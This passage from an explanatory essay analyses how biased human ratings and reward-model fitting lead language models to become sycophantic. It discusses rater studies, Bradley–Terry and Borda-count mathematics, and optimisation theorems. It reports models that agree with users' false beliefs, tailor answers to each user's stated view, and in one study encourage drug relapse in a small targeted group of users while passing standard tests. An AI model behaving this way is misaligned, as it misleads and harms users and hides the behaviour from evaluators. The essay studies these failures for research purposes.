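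Users choose which of a chatbot's responses to rate, and this skews their feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, reports that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot wished them good night, and to skip rating clarifying questions earlier on. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict approval by recognising the type of use, without assessing the quality of the response. The developers stopped optimising directly for these signals and used them only as an additional score for ranking candidate responses.

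Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia offer two explanations for why raters would favour a response that agrees with a false belief in the prompt. Raters may find agreement more supportive, even if they don't share the belief. Or they may favour the response that matches their own belief, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. Self-agreement should be strongest under author-coupled labelling, where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because the belief in the prompt is then the rater's own. The researchers conjecture, but don't test, that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than labelling by independent raters.

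Nobody else seems to have tested it cleanly either. The dataset comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues looks promising at first, since Chatbot Arena, where users rate answers to their own prompts, shows a much stronger preference for agreement than Community Alignment. But *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, explains that its annotators wrote some of the opening prompts and every later one. Much of that dataset is author-coupled too, and it has the smallest gap of the three. HH-RLHF is also hard to use as an independent-labelling control, because its crowdworkers were, as Williams and colleagues point out, talking to the model themselves. The datasets differ in pay, instructions, topics and the way developers generated the candidate responses, and any of these could explain the gap. (Language probably doesn't, since the English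 part of Community Alignment gives a gap of only +0.7 points.)

Community Alignment could support a better comparison, one between the prompts that annotators wrote and those that the researchers supplied. An even better study would have each prompt's writer and strangers rate the same responses to it.

Two recent experiments cover the author's half of that design, in which people judge their own conversations. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. On five-point scales, people who talked to the version told to put accuracy before agreement rated it 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.64 lower for satisfaction than others rated the unmodified model. Versions told to be sycophantic scored no higher than the unmodified one, which was already fairly agreeable. The accuracy-first version may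 also have sounded colder, and the study can't separate the two effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were also more likely to pick it as the chatbot that understood them best, but not as the one that gave the most useful advice. Neither experiment shows whether a stranger reading the same conversations would have judged them differently.

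Independent raters don't know what the author wanted. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared writers' own labels for the emotions in their posts with outsiders' labels and found agreement ranging from 0 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Outsiders are better suited to judging whether a factual claim is true than whether a reply comforted its recipient.

### Why the system learns to match the user

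If evaluators share an error, a system trained on their approval will probably repeat it to everyone. A sycophantic system instead changes its answer depending on who is asking. Suppose 60% of users believe a claim and 40% reject it, each user rates their own conversation, and each approves only of answers that match their own view.

| Policy | Users who approve | Correct answers if the claim is true | Correct answers if the claim is false |
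|---|---|---|---|
| Always endorse the claim | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Always reject the claim | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Match the user's stated view | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Suppose 60% of users believe a claim and 40% reject it, and each user states their view in the prompt and approves only of answers that agree with it. A policy that gives everyone the same answer can please at most 60% of users, while a policy that matches each user's view pleases them all. Training on approval therefore favours matching, even if the claim is true. In that case, the majority of all users is right, and a fixed-answer policy trained on their votes would be right every time, but the matching policy gives a false answer to 40% of users. The divergence region, where most raters are wrong, consists of the prompts that state the false view, since everyone who rates those prompts holds it.

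A policy can match an evaluator's belief only if it has some cue to that belief. A leading question, a profession or an earlier message may be enough. If users split 60 to 40 and only half of them reveal their belief, a policy that matches those users and gives everyone else the popular answer still pleases 80%. The cue doesn't help when independent raters vote for what they themselves believe, because they split 60 to 40 whatever the prompt's author wrote. The policy then does best by giving the popular answer every time. The cue becomes useful again if independent raters, out of politeness, prefer answers that agree with the prompt's author. Shapira and colleagues note that such a bias can favour opposite answers to the same question, depending on which view the prompt expresses.

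Models respond to these cues. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question. A profile that matched the question's author raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while someone else's profile made little difference. AI evaluators can show the same bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports that models rated identical text differently depending on whether the user claimed to like it. A reward model fitted to one AI judge's preferences gave positive weight to sycophancy, although the judge's written principles discouraged it.

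Removing the user's cue can distinguish sycophancy from a popular error. The four versions of the model in Naveed and Fain's study scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test with neutral questions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer on another test, final accuracy was 82% for the version told to be accurate, 60% for the unmodified one and 9% for the most sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain also described 1,591 personal conflicts from each side. The most sycophantic version told both parties that they were not at fault in 63% of cases, and the unmodified version did so in 25%. A model that was merely wrong about who was to blame would have blamed the same person both times.

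A small minority of evaluators can teach a model to behave badly towards them if a cue identifies them. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users seeking something like therapy. Only 2% of these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful desires, such as relapsing into drug use. The model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the other 98%, and its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change. In a vote, most users would have rejected the behaviour, but each user rated only their own conversation.

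Sycophancy may start before preference feedback, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models. Before any preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example responses, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by about 4 points on average. In these models, much of the tendency to match the user came from the text they imitated, and preference training often failed to remove it.

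## Errors that human raters share

A study can show that most raters are wrong only if several people judge the same responses and the better response is known independently. Most studies of human feedback meet only one of these conditions. A dataset with one vote per comparison can show that people lean towards agreement, but not whether most people would make the same mistake on the same item. A survey of which chatbot people like collects many votes but has no correct answer to check them against.

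Pooling ratings removes noise and individual biases, but not a bias that most raters share on the same item. Such a shared bias is harder to demonstrate than the other two.

### Preferences in 15,000 comparisons

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features. These included which response was more truthful, more polite, more assertive, and closer to the beliefs the user had stated or implied. They then fitted a logistic regression to the human choices:

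P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)).

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much that feature matters to raters.

The regression predicted 71.3% of human choices in comparisons it had not seen. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, so the regression's 23 features capture most of what such a model can learn. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

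Small effects can add up. If four features each had the maximum effect and all favoured the same response, raters would choose it about 72% of the time.

However, the regression doesn't show that raters prefer falsehoods. It estimates the effect of matching the user's beliefs when two responses are equal on every other feature, including truthfulness. A response that endorses a false belief is normally the less truthful of the two, so raters would favor it for matching the belief but disfavor it for being less truthful. The belief-matching feature also includes cases where the user was right.

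The regression also cannot distinguish a bias that all raters share from one that only some have. A 56% preference for agreement could mean that every rater leans slightly that way, or that 12% of raters always choose the agreeing response while the other 88% choose at random. In the second case, if the 88% knew the right answer to a question, they would easily outvote the rest.

### The misconception test

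The experiment with 266 misconceptions, which supplied the blue-vein example, comes closer to what is needed because it has five votes and a correct answer for each pair. About half of the misconceptions came from TruthfulQA, a test based on common false beliefs, and a podcast about bad health advice. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them.

Sharma and colleagues made the wrong answers as persuasive as they could. They told a language model to deceive people subtly, sampled 4,096 responses, and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. They produced the corrections by asking the same model to refute the misconception, apparently without selecting the best of many responses. The test therefore measures how well people resist a polished argument for something false, which is harder than spotting an ordinary mistake.

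The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction. They had not written the prompts, so they could not have been favoring responses that agreed with their own statements, although some may still have held the misconception.

The results also include the majority verdict of each group of five. Sharma and colleagues refer to this experiment when they list pooling more people's preferences as a way to improve a preference model. Whether pooling would keep helping depends on how the errors are spread over the misconceptions. If the average rater is right 70% of the time, every misconception could be equally hard, or raters could be 80% accurate on four fifths of them and 30% accurate on the rest.

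| | All equally hard | One in five misleads most people |
|---|---|---|
| Average rater is right | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of 5 is right | 84% | 79% |
| Majority of 101 is right | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Unanimous wrong votes expected in 266 | fewer than 1 | 9 |

In the second case, a fifth of the misconceptions lie in the divergence region, but with five raters the two cases look similar. Each level of difficulty contains only about 33 misconceptions, so chance typically moves the majority's score by 6 or 7 points, more than the 5 points that separate the two cases. The average and majority scores at each level therefore can't distinguish the cases. The number of unanimous wrong votes would be much more informative, because noise rarely makes all five raters wrong on the same question.

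The raters are less accurate on harder items, which suggests that their errors are not purely random. If raters do worse on the same items, their mistakes have a common cause, but that cause may not be strong enough to mislead most of them.

Two features of the test complicate that reading. The difficulty levels are based on the probabilities Claude 2 gave the misconceptions, and 76% of those were below 1%, so the six or so easiest levels differ from one another by fractions of a percentage point. The correct answers are also less certain at the hardest levels. Sharma and colleagues warn that some of their misconceptions may be true, and a true claim would probably have landed in the harder groups. The hardest group includes the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking, and a majority that preferred the response agreeing with it might not be wrong.

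### Confident style and missed errors

Better evidence of a shared error comes from an older experiment about tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some outputs cautious and others assertive. Crowdworkers then marked whether each output contained factual errors. Unlike the raters in the misconception test, they were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers took the most common of about four judgements per output and carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves.

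The first two columns of figures below give the share of outputs marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals. The last column, the share of errors that the crowd missed, is calculated from them on the assumption that every error the crowd reported was real. If some were not, the true share is higher.

| Style | Crowd, pooled | Researchers | Errors the crowd missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | at least 43% |
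| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | at least 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | at least 91% |

Crowd raters judged assertive outputs the most accurate and cautious ones the least, the reverse of the researchers' ranking. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes, but the raters apparently took hesitation as a sign of error.

A majority shares this bias, since the crowd's figures are already pooled verdicts. Raters can also share it without believing anything false. A rater who skips the checking will mark an output as correct by default, and if most raters skip it, the majority does too. Suppose that each of four raters catches a given error 30% of the time. At least three of them catch it only 8% of the time, so a majority vote does much worse than a single rater. At least one of them catches it 76% of the time. Rejecting every output that receives a flag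 would therefore catch far more errors, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, about 19% of sound outputs would receive at least one flag.

The researchers' own labels are an imperfect standard, because the researchers knew what the experiment was for and concede that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. The 300 outputs they checked covered five styles (the other two varied the complexity of the language), so each row is based on 60 outputs at most. At that sample size, the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance, so the reversed ranking is less certain than it looks. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance.

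Ordinary carelessness doesn't explain these errors either. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that belonged to a different prompt, and the raters scored it below the response beside it over 97% of the time. But they also marked these misplaced responses as factually wrong more often, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Their poor general impression of a response had affected how they judged its facts, and a good impression presumably works in the same way.

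When a separate group of raters scored overall quality, factual errors lowered the scores only a little, and refusing to answer lowered them most. The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68, but this doesn't establish which causes the other, since being good may itself make a response sound more assertive.

Other surface features can have a similar effect. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators scored model answers over three rounds and tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. Sometimes they gave unanimous scores for different reasons. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, since each rater may have noticed a different irrelevant feature. The finding does not include a count of how often the majority was wrong.

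Users in *Substance over Style* (2025) ranked five AI coaching agents, and their overall preferences followed their rankings for substance more closely than their rankings for style. One agent that kept asking questions did badly because users felt it gave them too little. But the users judged the substance themselves, so confident but mistaken coaching could have ranked high for substance. The study is good evidence that people don't want polish without substance, but it can't show whether they notice when polished content is false.

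### Answers that take the user's side

Recent studies of flattery mostly use personal advice, which often has no agreed correct answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used a partial substitute: votes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users judge who was at fault. They chose four dilemmas in which the voters had blamed the poster. About 1,600 participants imagined being the poster and read a single reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's actions.

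Participants rated the endorsing reply higher in quality, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 0.90 in another. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic version scored 0.46 points higher, and people were more willing to return to it.

One of these experiments also varied tone. In both the endorsing and the disapproving versions, half of the replies were warm and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. Endorsement significantly affected the quality ratings, but tone did not. This helps address a problem in Naveed and Fain's study, where the accuracy-first chatbot may have lost points for sounding cold. At least in the dilemmas that Cheng and colleagues used, people preferred the endorsement itself, not just a friendlier voice.

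The Reddit voters blamed the poster, while participants who imagined themselves as the poster gave higher ratings to a reply that excused the behaviour. If the voters were right, the participants shared a bias that matters for training, because their mean rating ranks the worse reply first. The voters' verdict is also a consensus rather than ground truth, though the voters probably judged better, since they had nothing to defend. However, the participants were rating a reply and the voters were judging a person, and someone can find a supportive reply better without thinking it correct.

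A difference in mean ratings also doesn't show that a majority of users agreed. In the live-chat experiment, the reported margin of error implies that individual ratings varied by about 1.4 points around their average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the other chatbot about 59% of the time.

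In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 54.6% of participants chose to keep talking to the sycophantic chatbot, a majority even with two alternatives on offer. Another experiment in the paper helps explain this choice. In it, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one felt more validated, by 0.73 standard deviations, and more cared for, by 0.54. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07, which could easily be chance. A developer who asked these users which chatbot they preferred would get a majority for sycophancy, but might get no clear answer by asking which gave more useful information.

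The results also depend on what sycophantic responses are compared with. Naveed and Fain's sycophantic chatbots may have gained nothing over the unmodified model because that model already agreed with users' stated views in 72% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, compared endorsement with outright disapproval.

Naveed and Fain's users also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the unmodified model, by about half a point out of five. The conversations were about stronger content moderation, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics, which are questions with no correct answer, so the lower trust doesn't show that people distrust accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy in separate tests and say they can't tell whether users would prefer less accurate responses. Their result shows that people who disagree about policy like to have their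 view respected, but it is little evidence about errors of fact.

### Raters who don't notice a swap

Some preferences may be too weak to count as a bias in any direction. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for people's failure to notice that someone has switched the option they chose. In the original experiments, people picked the more attractive of two faces and caught only 13% of the switches. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same kind of switch with 50 people doing an ordinary RLHF task. They read a conversation, chose the better of two responses, and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page showed only the rejected response and presented it as the one they had chosen.

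Participants caught 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people caught none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other response, which states that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate. Some people may have noticed more than they reported, since 40% showed some form of awareness of the swaps.

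People who failed to notice the swap either remembered their choices poorly or didn't hold them firmly enough to object. This doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are meaningless. People can forget good judgements, and the swap came after the vote, so a normal dataset would have kept the original choice.

The level of agreement is more direct evidence of noise. Participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of comparisons. Two independent raters who each pick the better response 67% of the time would agree about that often. If independent errors were the whole explanation, a majority of five raters would be right about 80% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost always. But the agreement rate alone can't rule out shared errors.

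Wu argues that pooling won't solve the problem, because the wording and layout of a task shape people's preferences in systematic ways. That may well be true, but the swap experiment doesn't test it. Each participant saw whichever response they had rejected, so the swaps didn't push the group towards any particular answer. The experiment found that individual judgements were unstable, and averaging across a large panel removes most of that instability.

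*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found more signs of unreliable labels in the comparisons where a reward model disagreed with its own training data. After training on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF, an open reward model still scored the response the human had rejected higher in 26% of them. The researchers also asked GPT-4 which response was more helpful or harmless. GPT-4 agreed with the human on 86% of the comparisons where the reward model had agreed with the human both before and after this training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed both times.

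Many of those disputed labels are probably slips or close calls, though two language models can also share a bias that the human raters lack. The method would miss most errors that cause a wrong consensus, because a reward model learns patterns that recur across many votes. If most raters favour confident mistakes, the model will tend to score them higher too, and those comparisons will count among the 74% on which model and humans agree.

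## How biased comparisons produce a reward that favours agreement

When raters sometimes prefer a response that endorses a user's mistake, a reward model trained on their comparisons may learn to score such responses higher. Whether it does depends on which responses they compared, how lopsided their votes were, and how the fitting procedure combines conflicting votes.

### How votes become scores

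In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters prefer a polished agreeing response to a correction by four to one, as in the blue-vein example, the polished response scores 1.39 points higher than the correction. If 60% of raters prefer the correction to a blunt agreeing response, the correction scores 0.41 points higher than the blunt one. The polished response then scores 1.79 points higher than the blunt one, so the model predicts that 86% of raters will prefer it. If 86% do, the model fits these three responses.

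Fitting starts with arbitrary scores and goes through the votes. Each vote raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, by more if the model had given the winner a low probability of winning. The scores settle when each response's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding the same number to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. In a real reward model, a neural network computes the scores, so changing one response's score also changes the scores of similar responses.

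The procedure ignores who cast each vote. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility of a "mythical user", the single imaginary person whose tastes best explain everyone's votes.

### The mixed-pair bias statistic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia consider prompts that contain a false belief and divide the possible responses into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. They define the mean reward gap as the average reward of the agreeing responses minus the average reward of the correcting ones, with each response weighted by how often the base policy produces it. If the gap is positive, light optimisation will make the model more sycophantic.

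To find out which votes create the gap, Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited votes and a reward model that can give any response any score. They look only at mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting response. Comparing two agreeing responses can show which is better written, but gives no information about how either would do against a correction. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds that agreement wins:

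B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing response.

B and the mean reward gap have the same sign if the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes (Theorem 4). In that case, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two scores. The average of those differences is the difference between the two group averages, which is the gap. So B and the gap are equal.

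In the example above, if the base policy produces the polished and the blunt agreeing responses equally often, B is (1.39 − 0.41)/2 = 0.49, and the reward favours agreement on average. If it produces the blunt one 90% of the time, B is −0.23, and the reward favours correction on average. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, so B depends on the base policy as well as the raters. A developer who measures B on one model's responses therefore can't assume it holds for another's.

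### Why this is not majority rule

Suppose agreement wins 60% of the votes on nine mixed pairs in ten, and 1% on the tenth. It wins 54% of all votes and a majority on 90% of pairs. But the average log-odds are

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09,

so the reward favours correction. The few crushing defeats outweigh the many narrow wins.

The same arithmetic can make the reward favour agreement over the truth even when raters usually choose corrections. If agreement wins 40% of votes on nine pairs in ten and 99% on the tenth, it loses most comparisons and most votes, but B is +0.09. A developer who saw raters choose corrections 54% of the time might reasonably expect the reward to favour corrections.

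Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible whenever agreement wins less than 100% of the time. In practice, it requires fairly close votes. If agreement won 95% of votes on 98 of every 100 pairs, raters would have to reject it on the other two by odds of more than 10⁶² to one to cause a reversal. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured only small preferences for agreement. In Chatbot Arena, wrongly agreeing responses won about 55% of the time, and at that level a minority of pairs with lopsided votes against agreement could easily cause a reversal.

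B is also hard to measure when it depends on lopsided pairs. In the 60% and 1% example, B changes sign if agreement's share on the tenth pair rises from 1% to just over 2.5%. With five votes per pair, both shares would usually produce the same result, five votes to none against agreement.

Taking a majority vote before fitting the reward removes the difference between a narrow win and a large one. If a large panel votes on every pair and the developer treats each verdict as 99% certain, the average log-odds in the first example rise from −0.09 to +3.7. The reward would then strongly favour agreement, although the raw votes favoured correction.

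### When one scale does not fit the votes

Often no set of scores reproduces all the votes. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that fitting a reward model then finds the closest approximation to the votes, measured by KL divergence. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more. The learned scores therefore depend partly on which comparisons the developer chose to collect.

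In that case B can have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing and two correcting responses. One agreeing response, *b*, beats the correction *d* 98% of the time, but *d* beats the other correction, *c*, 94% of the time, and *c* beats *b* 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can represent. B is +0.316, mostly because of the 98% win, but the fitted scores give *b* only a 58% chance of beating *d*, and the mean reward gap is −0.066. The most common mixed comparison is *b* against *c*, which the correction usually wins. The fit also depends on the votes between *c* and *d*, which B ignores because both are corrections.

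Theorem 5 limits how far the gap can fall below B:

gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

Here ε is the average error in the model's predicted vote shares on mixed pairs, and all actual and predicted shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. The divisor is needed because log-odds change quickly near 0% and 100%, so a small error in a share there can correspond to a large difference in scores. If all shares lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of one percentage point lowers the guaranteed gap by 0.11. If they range from 1% to 99%, the same error lowers it by about 1.

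This makes the theorem most useful when votes are moderate. In the example with the cycle, it guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below about 0.6 percentage points, but the actual error is about 17. The 60% and 1% example would also need an almost perfect fit. A developer with lopsided votes would do better to compare the fitted rewards of agreeing and correcting responses directly.

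### Pooling raters who differ

The lopsided votes so far came from particular pairs of responses, but they can also come from particular raters. Suppose there is only one agreeing response and one correcting response. Nine in ten raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time, and the rest choose it 1% of the time.

| 60% on nine in ten, 1% on the tenth | Mean reward gap | Favoured response |
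|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses differ | −0.09 | Correction |
| Raters differ | +0.16 | Agreement |

The numbers are the same, but the fit combines them in a different order. Across pairs, it averages log-odds, so a strong preference on one pair counts heavily. Across raters, it averages the votes first, which gives 54% for agreement, and then takes the log-odds. This hides how strongly the tenth rater prefers correction. If a rater's log-odds measure how much better they think one response is than the other, the average opinion still favours correction by 0.09.

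Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, a passing mood, or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful response or the less harmful one. Their main theorem is that, when raters compare random pairs, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against all the candidates, including itself, with the comparison to itself counted as half a win.

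The reason lies in how fitting ends. At that point, the win rate that the scores predict for each response equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score and ranking by win rate must give the same order. (The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can score each response freely.)

A Borda count can rank a response first even though most raters prefer another response that also has higher average utility. The numbers below come from an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, with labels added for the blue-vein question. They show how much each group of raters values each of three responses. When comparing two responses, every rater votes for the one they value more.

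| | Correction | Agreement | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 57% | 60% | 33% |
| Fitted score | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

The correction beats each of the other responses by 60% to 40% and has by far the highest average utility. The majority is right on every pair, but agreement beats the evasive answer by 90% to 10%, and that wide margin gives agreement the highest learned reward. The reward model would predict that agreement beats the correction 54% of the time, although agreement actually loses 60% of those votes. Taking the majority verdict on each pair before fitting the reward model would have put the correction first, but the same step made things worse in the earlier example.

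In this example, agreement ranks first only if evasive answers make up more than a quarter of the candidates, even though no one considers an evasive answer a good response. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that rankings in direct preference optimisation also depend on the mix of candidates. In one example, raising a third response's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Collecting more votes won't help, because the result already assumes unlimited data.

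Shirali and colleagues also show that Borda counts can favour a response that few people value highly. In their example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility and the highest Borda count. A vague answer that neither endorses nor corrects a belief could likewise get a high Borda count despite low average utility.

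### Why votes may not reveal average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fitting method can always recover average utility from raters' votes. Suppose half the raters think response *b* is 3 points better than *a*, and the other half think it is 1 point worse. On average, *b* is better by 1. If instead half think *b* is 1 point better and half think it is 3 points worse, *b* is worse by 1 on average. If raters always vote for the response they prefer, both cases give a 50–50 split, so collecting more votes cannot distinguish them.

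The ranking is correct in some cases, such as when the raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, with an extra assumption that ordinary bell-shaped noise satisfies. But agreement with a false belief probably divides raters more than most features of a response do. The condition is therefore least plausible for comparisons involving such agreement, where it is most needed.

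Real raters are less consistent than those in the example, which makes it possible to learn how strong their preferences are. Someone who slightly prefers a response will sometimes vote against it, so the strength of the preference can be estimated from that person's repeated votes, but not from a single vote per person. Gölz and colleagues calculated how much utility can be lost when each rater makes only one comparison, with utilities between 0 and 1. If raters choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, then even with unlimited raters, every method has a worst case in which it achieves only about 39% of the best possible average utility. The loss on ordinary data may be much smaller.

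Aiyer and Shao (2026) showed in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that the number of repeated votes needed for each user and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must detect. The obvious method, which estimates each user's utilities and averages them, needs a number that grows with 1/Δ². But even a few repeats are hard to get. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, and those were mostly not repeats of the same comparison.

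Response times might supply the missing information more cheaply. In a standard psychological model of choice, people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that times and votes together can reveal the average preference even if each anonymous rater votes only once. They tested the method on simulated data and an existing dataset of choices between rewards received at different times, because standard preference datasets don't record response times. I doubt that the method would transfer easily to fact-checking. A rater who skips the checking also answers quickly, and under the model that speed would indicate a strong preference.

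What raters value is the right target for questions of taste, but on a question of fact their average utility can also favour the wrong answer. If most raters strongly value having their misconception confirmed, a method that recovers their average utility perfectly will favour answers that agree with them.

### Learning the spread of opinion

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, so a 60–40 vote produces the same small lead whether evaluators are nearly indifferent or two groups strongly disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained models to output a distribution of scores for each response. One version output a mean and a variance, and another output probabilities for ten possible scores.

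The researchers tested these models on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The standard was often obvious from the prompt, so they used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then gave the models pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of cases. The version with ten scores did so in 32% of cases when responses were ranked by the average of each distribution, but in only 13% when they were ranked by the low end. With the low-end ranking, accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

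*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model learns a mean and a variance from comparisons, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all its predicted votes unchanged. The doubling also preserves the order of responses by the low end of their distributions, but the absolute size of the disagreement is unknown. The paper's solution adds two rough labels per response, recording whether it meets a low and a high standard of quality. In the experiments, these labels came from other reward models or AI judges, so the labels could carry any bias those models or judges have towards agreement.

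A mean and a variance may also describe disagreement badly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compared learned distributions with repeated human ratings and found that raters often formed clusters or opposing camps instead of scattering around an average. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI raters to predict the full distribution of human judgements instead of a single correct label.

The distribution of ratings can show that raters disagree, but not which of them is right. In the table of blue-vein ratings near the start, the agreeing response has the higher mean, but the correction has the higher minimum because the one accurate rater gave the agreeing response a low rating. If the four biased raters had given the correction a 1, the same cautious rule would have rejected it. If the fifth rater had shared the misconception, the agreeing response would have had uniformly high ratings,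 and the model would have had no disagreement to learn.

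## How optimising that reward makes a model sycophantic

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection both make some of the base policy's responses more common and others rarer. Whether this increases sycophancy depends on which responses get high rewards and how often the base policy already agreed with false beliefs.

### Reweighting the base policy

Take one prompt that states a false belief. Shapira and colleagues write the goal of training as

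average reward − (1/β) × (KL divergence from the base policy),

where a larger β means more optimisation pressure. The policy that does best under this goal has a simple form:

new probability of *y* = (base probability of *y*) × e^(βr(*y*)) / Z.

In the ideal case, training multiplies each response's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Z is the average weight over the base policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Real training algorithms only approximate the resulting policy.

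Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, every correction has a reward of 0, and β is 2. Each agreeing response then has a weight of e², or about 7.4, and each correction has a weight of 1. If the base policy agrees half the time, the odds of agreement go from 1:1 to 7.4:1, so the trained policy agrees 88% of the time. If the base policy agrees 5% of the time, the odds go from 1:19 to 7.4:19, so the trained policy agrees 28% of the time.

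Theorem 1 gives the change for any pattern of rewards. Let A be 1 for an agreeing response and 0 for a correcting one. Then

increase in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance across the base policy's responses, meaning the average of the product minus the product of the averages. The proof is short. The new agreement rate is the average of A × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate, which is the average of A, and putting both terms over Z leaves the covariance on top. Since Z is always positive, agreement rises exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average weight than corrections. In the 50% example, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (7.39 − 1) = 1.60 and Z is 4.19, which gives the increase of 38 percentage points.

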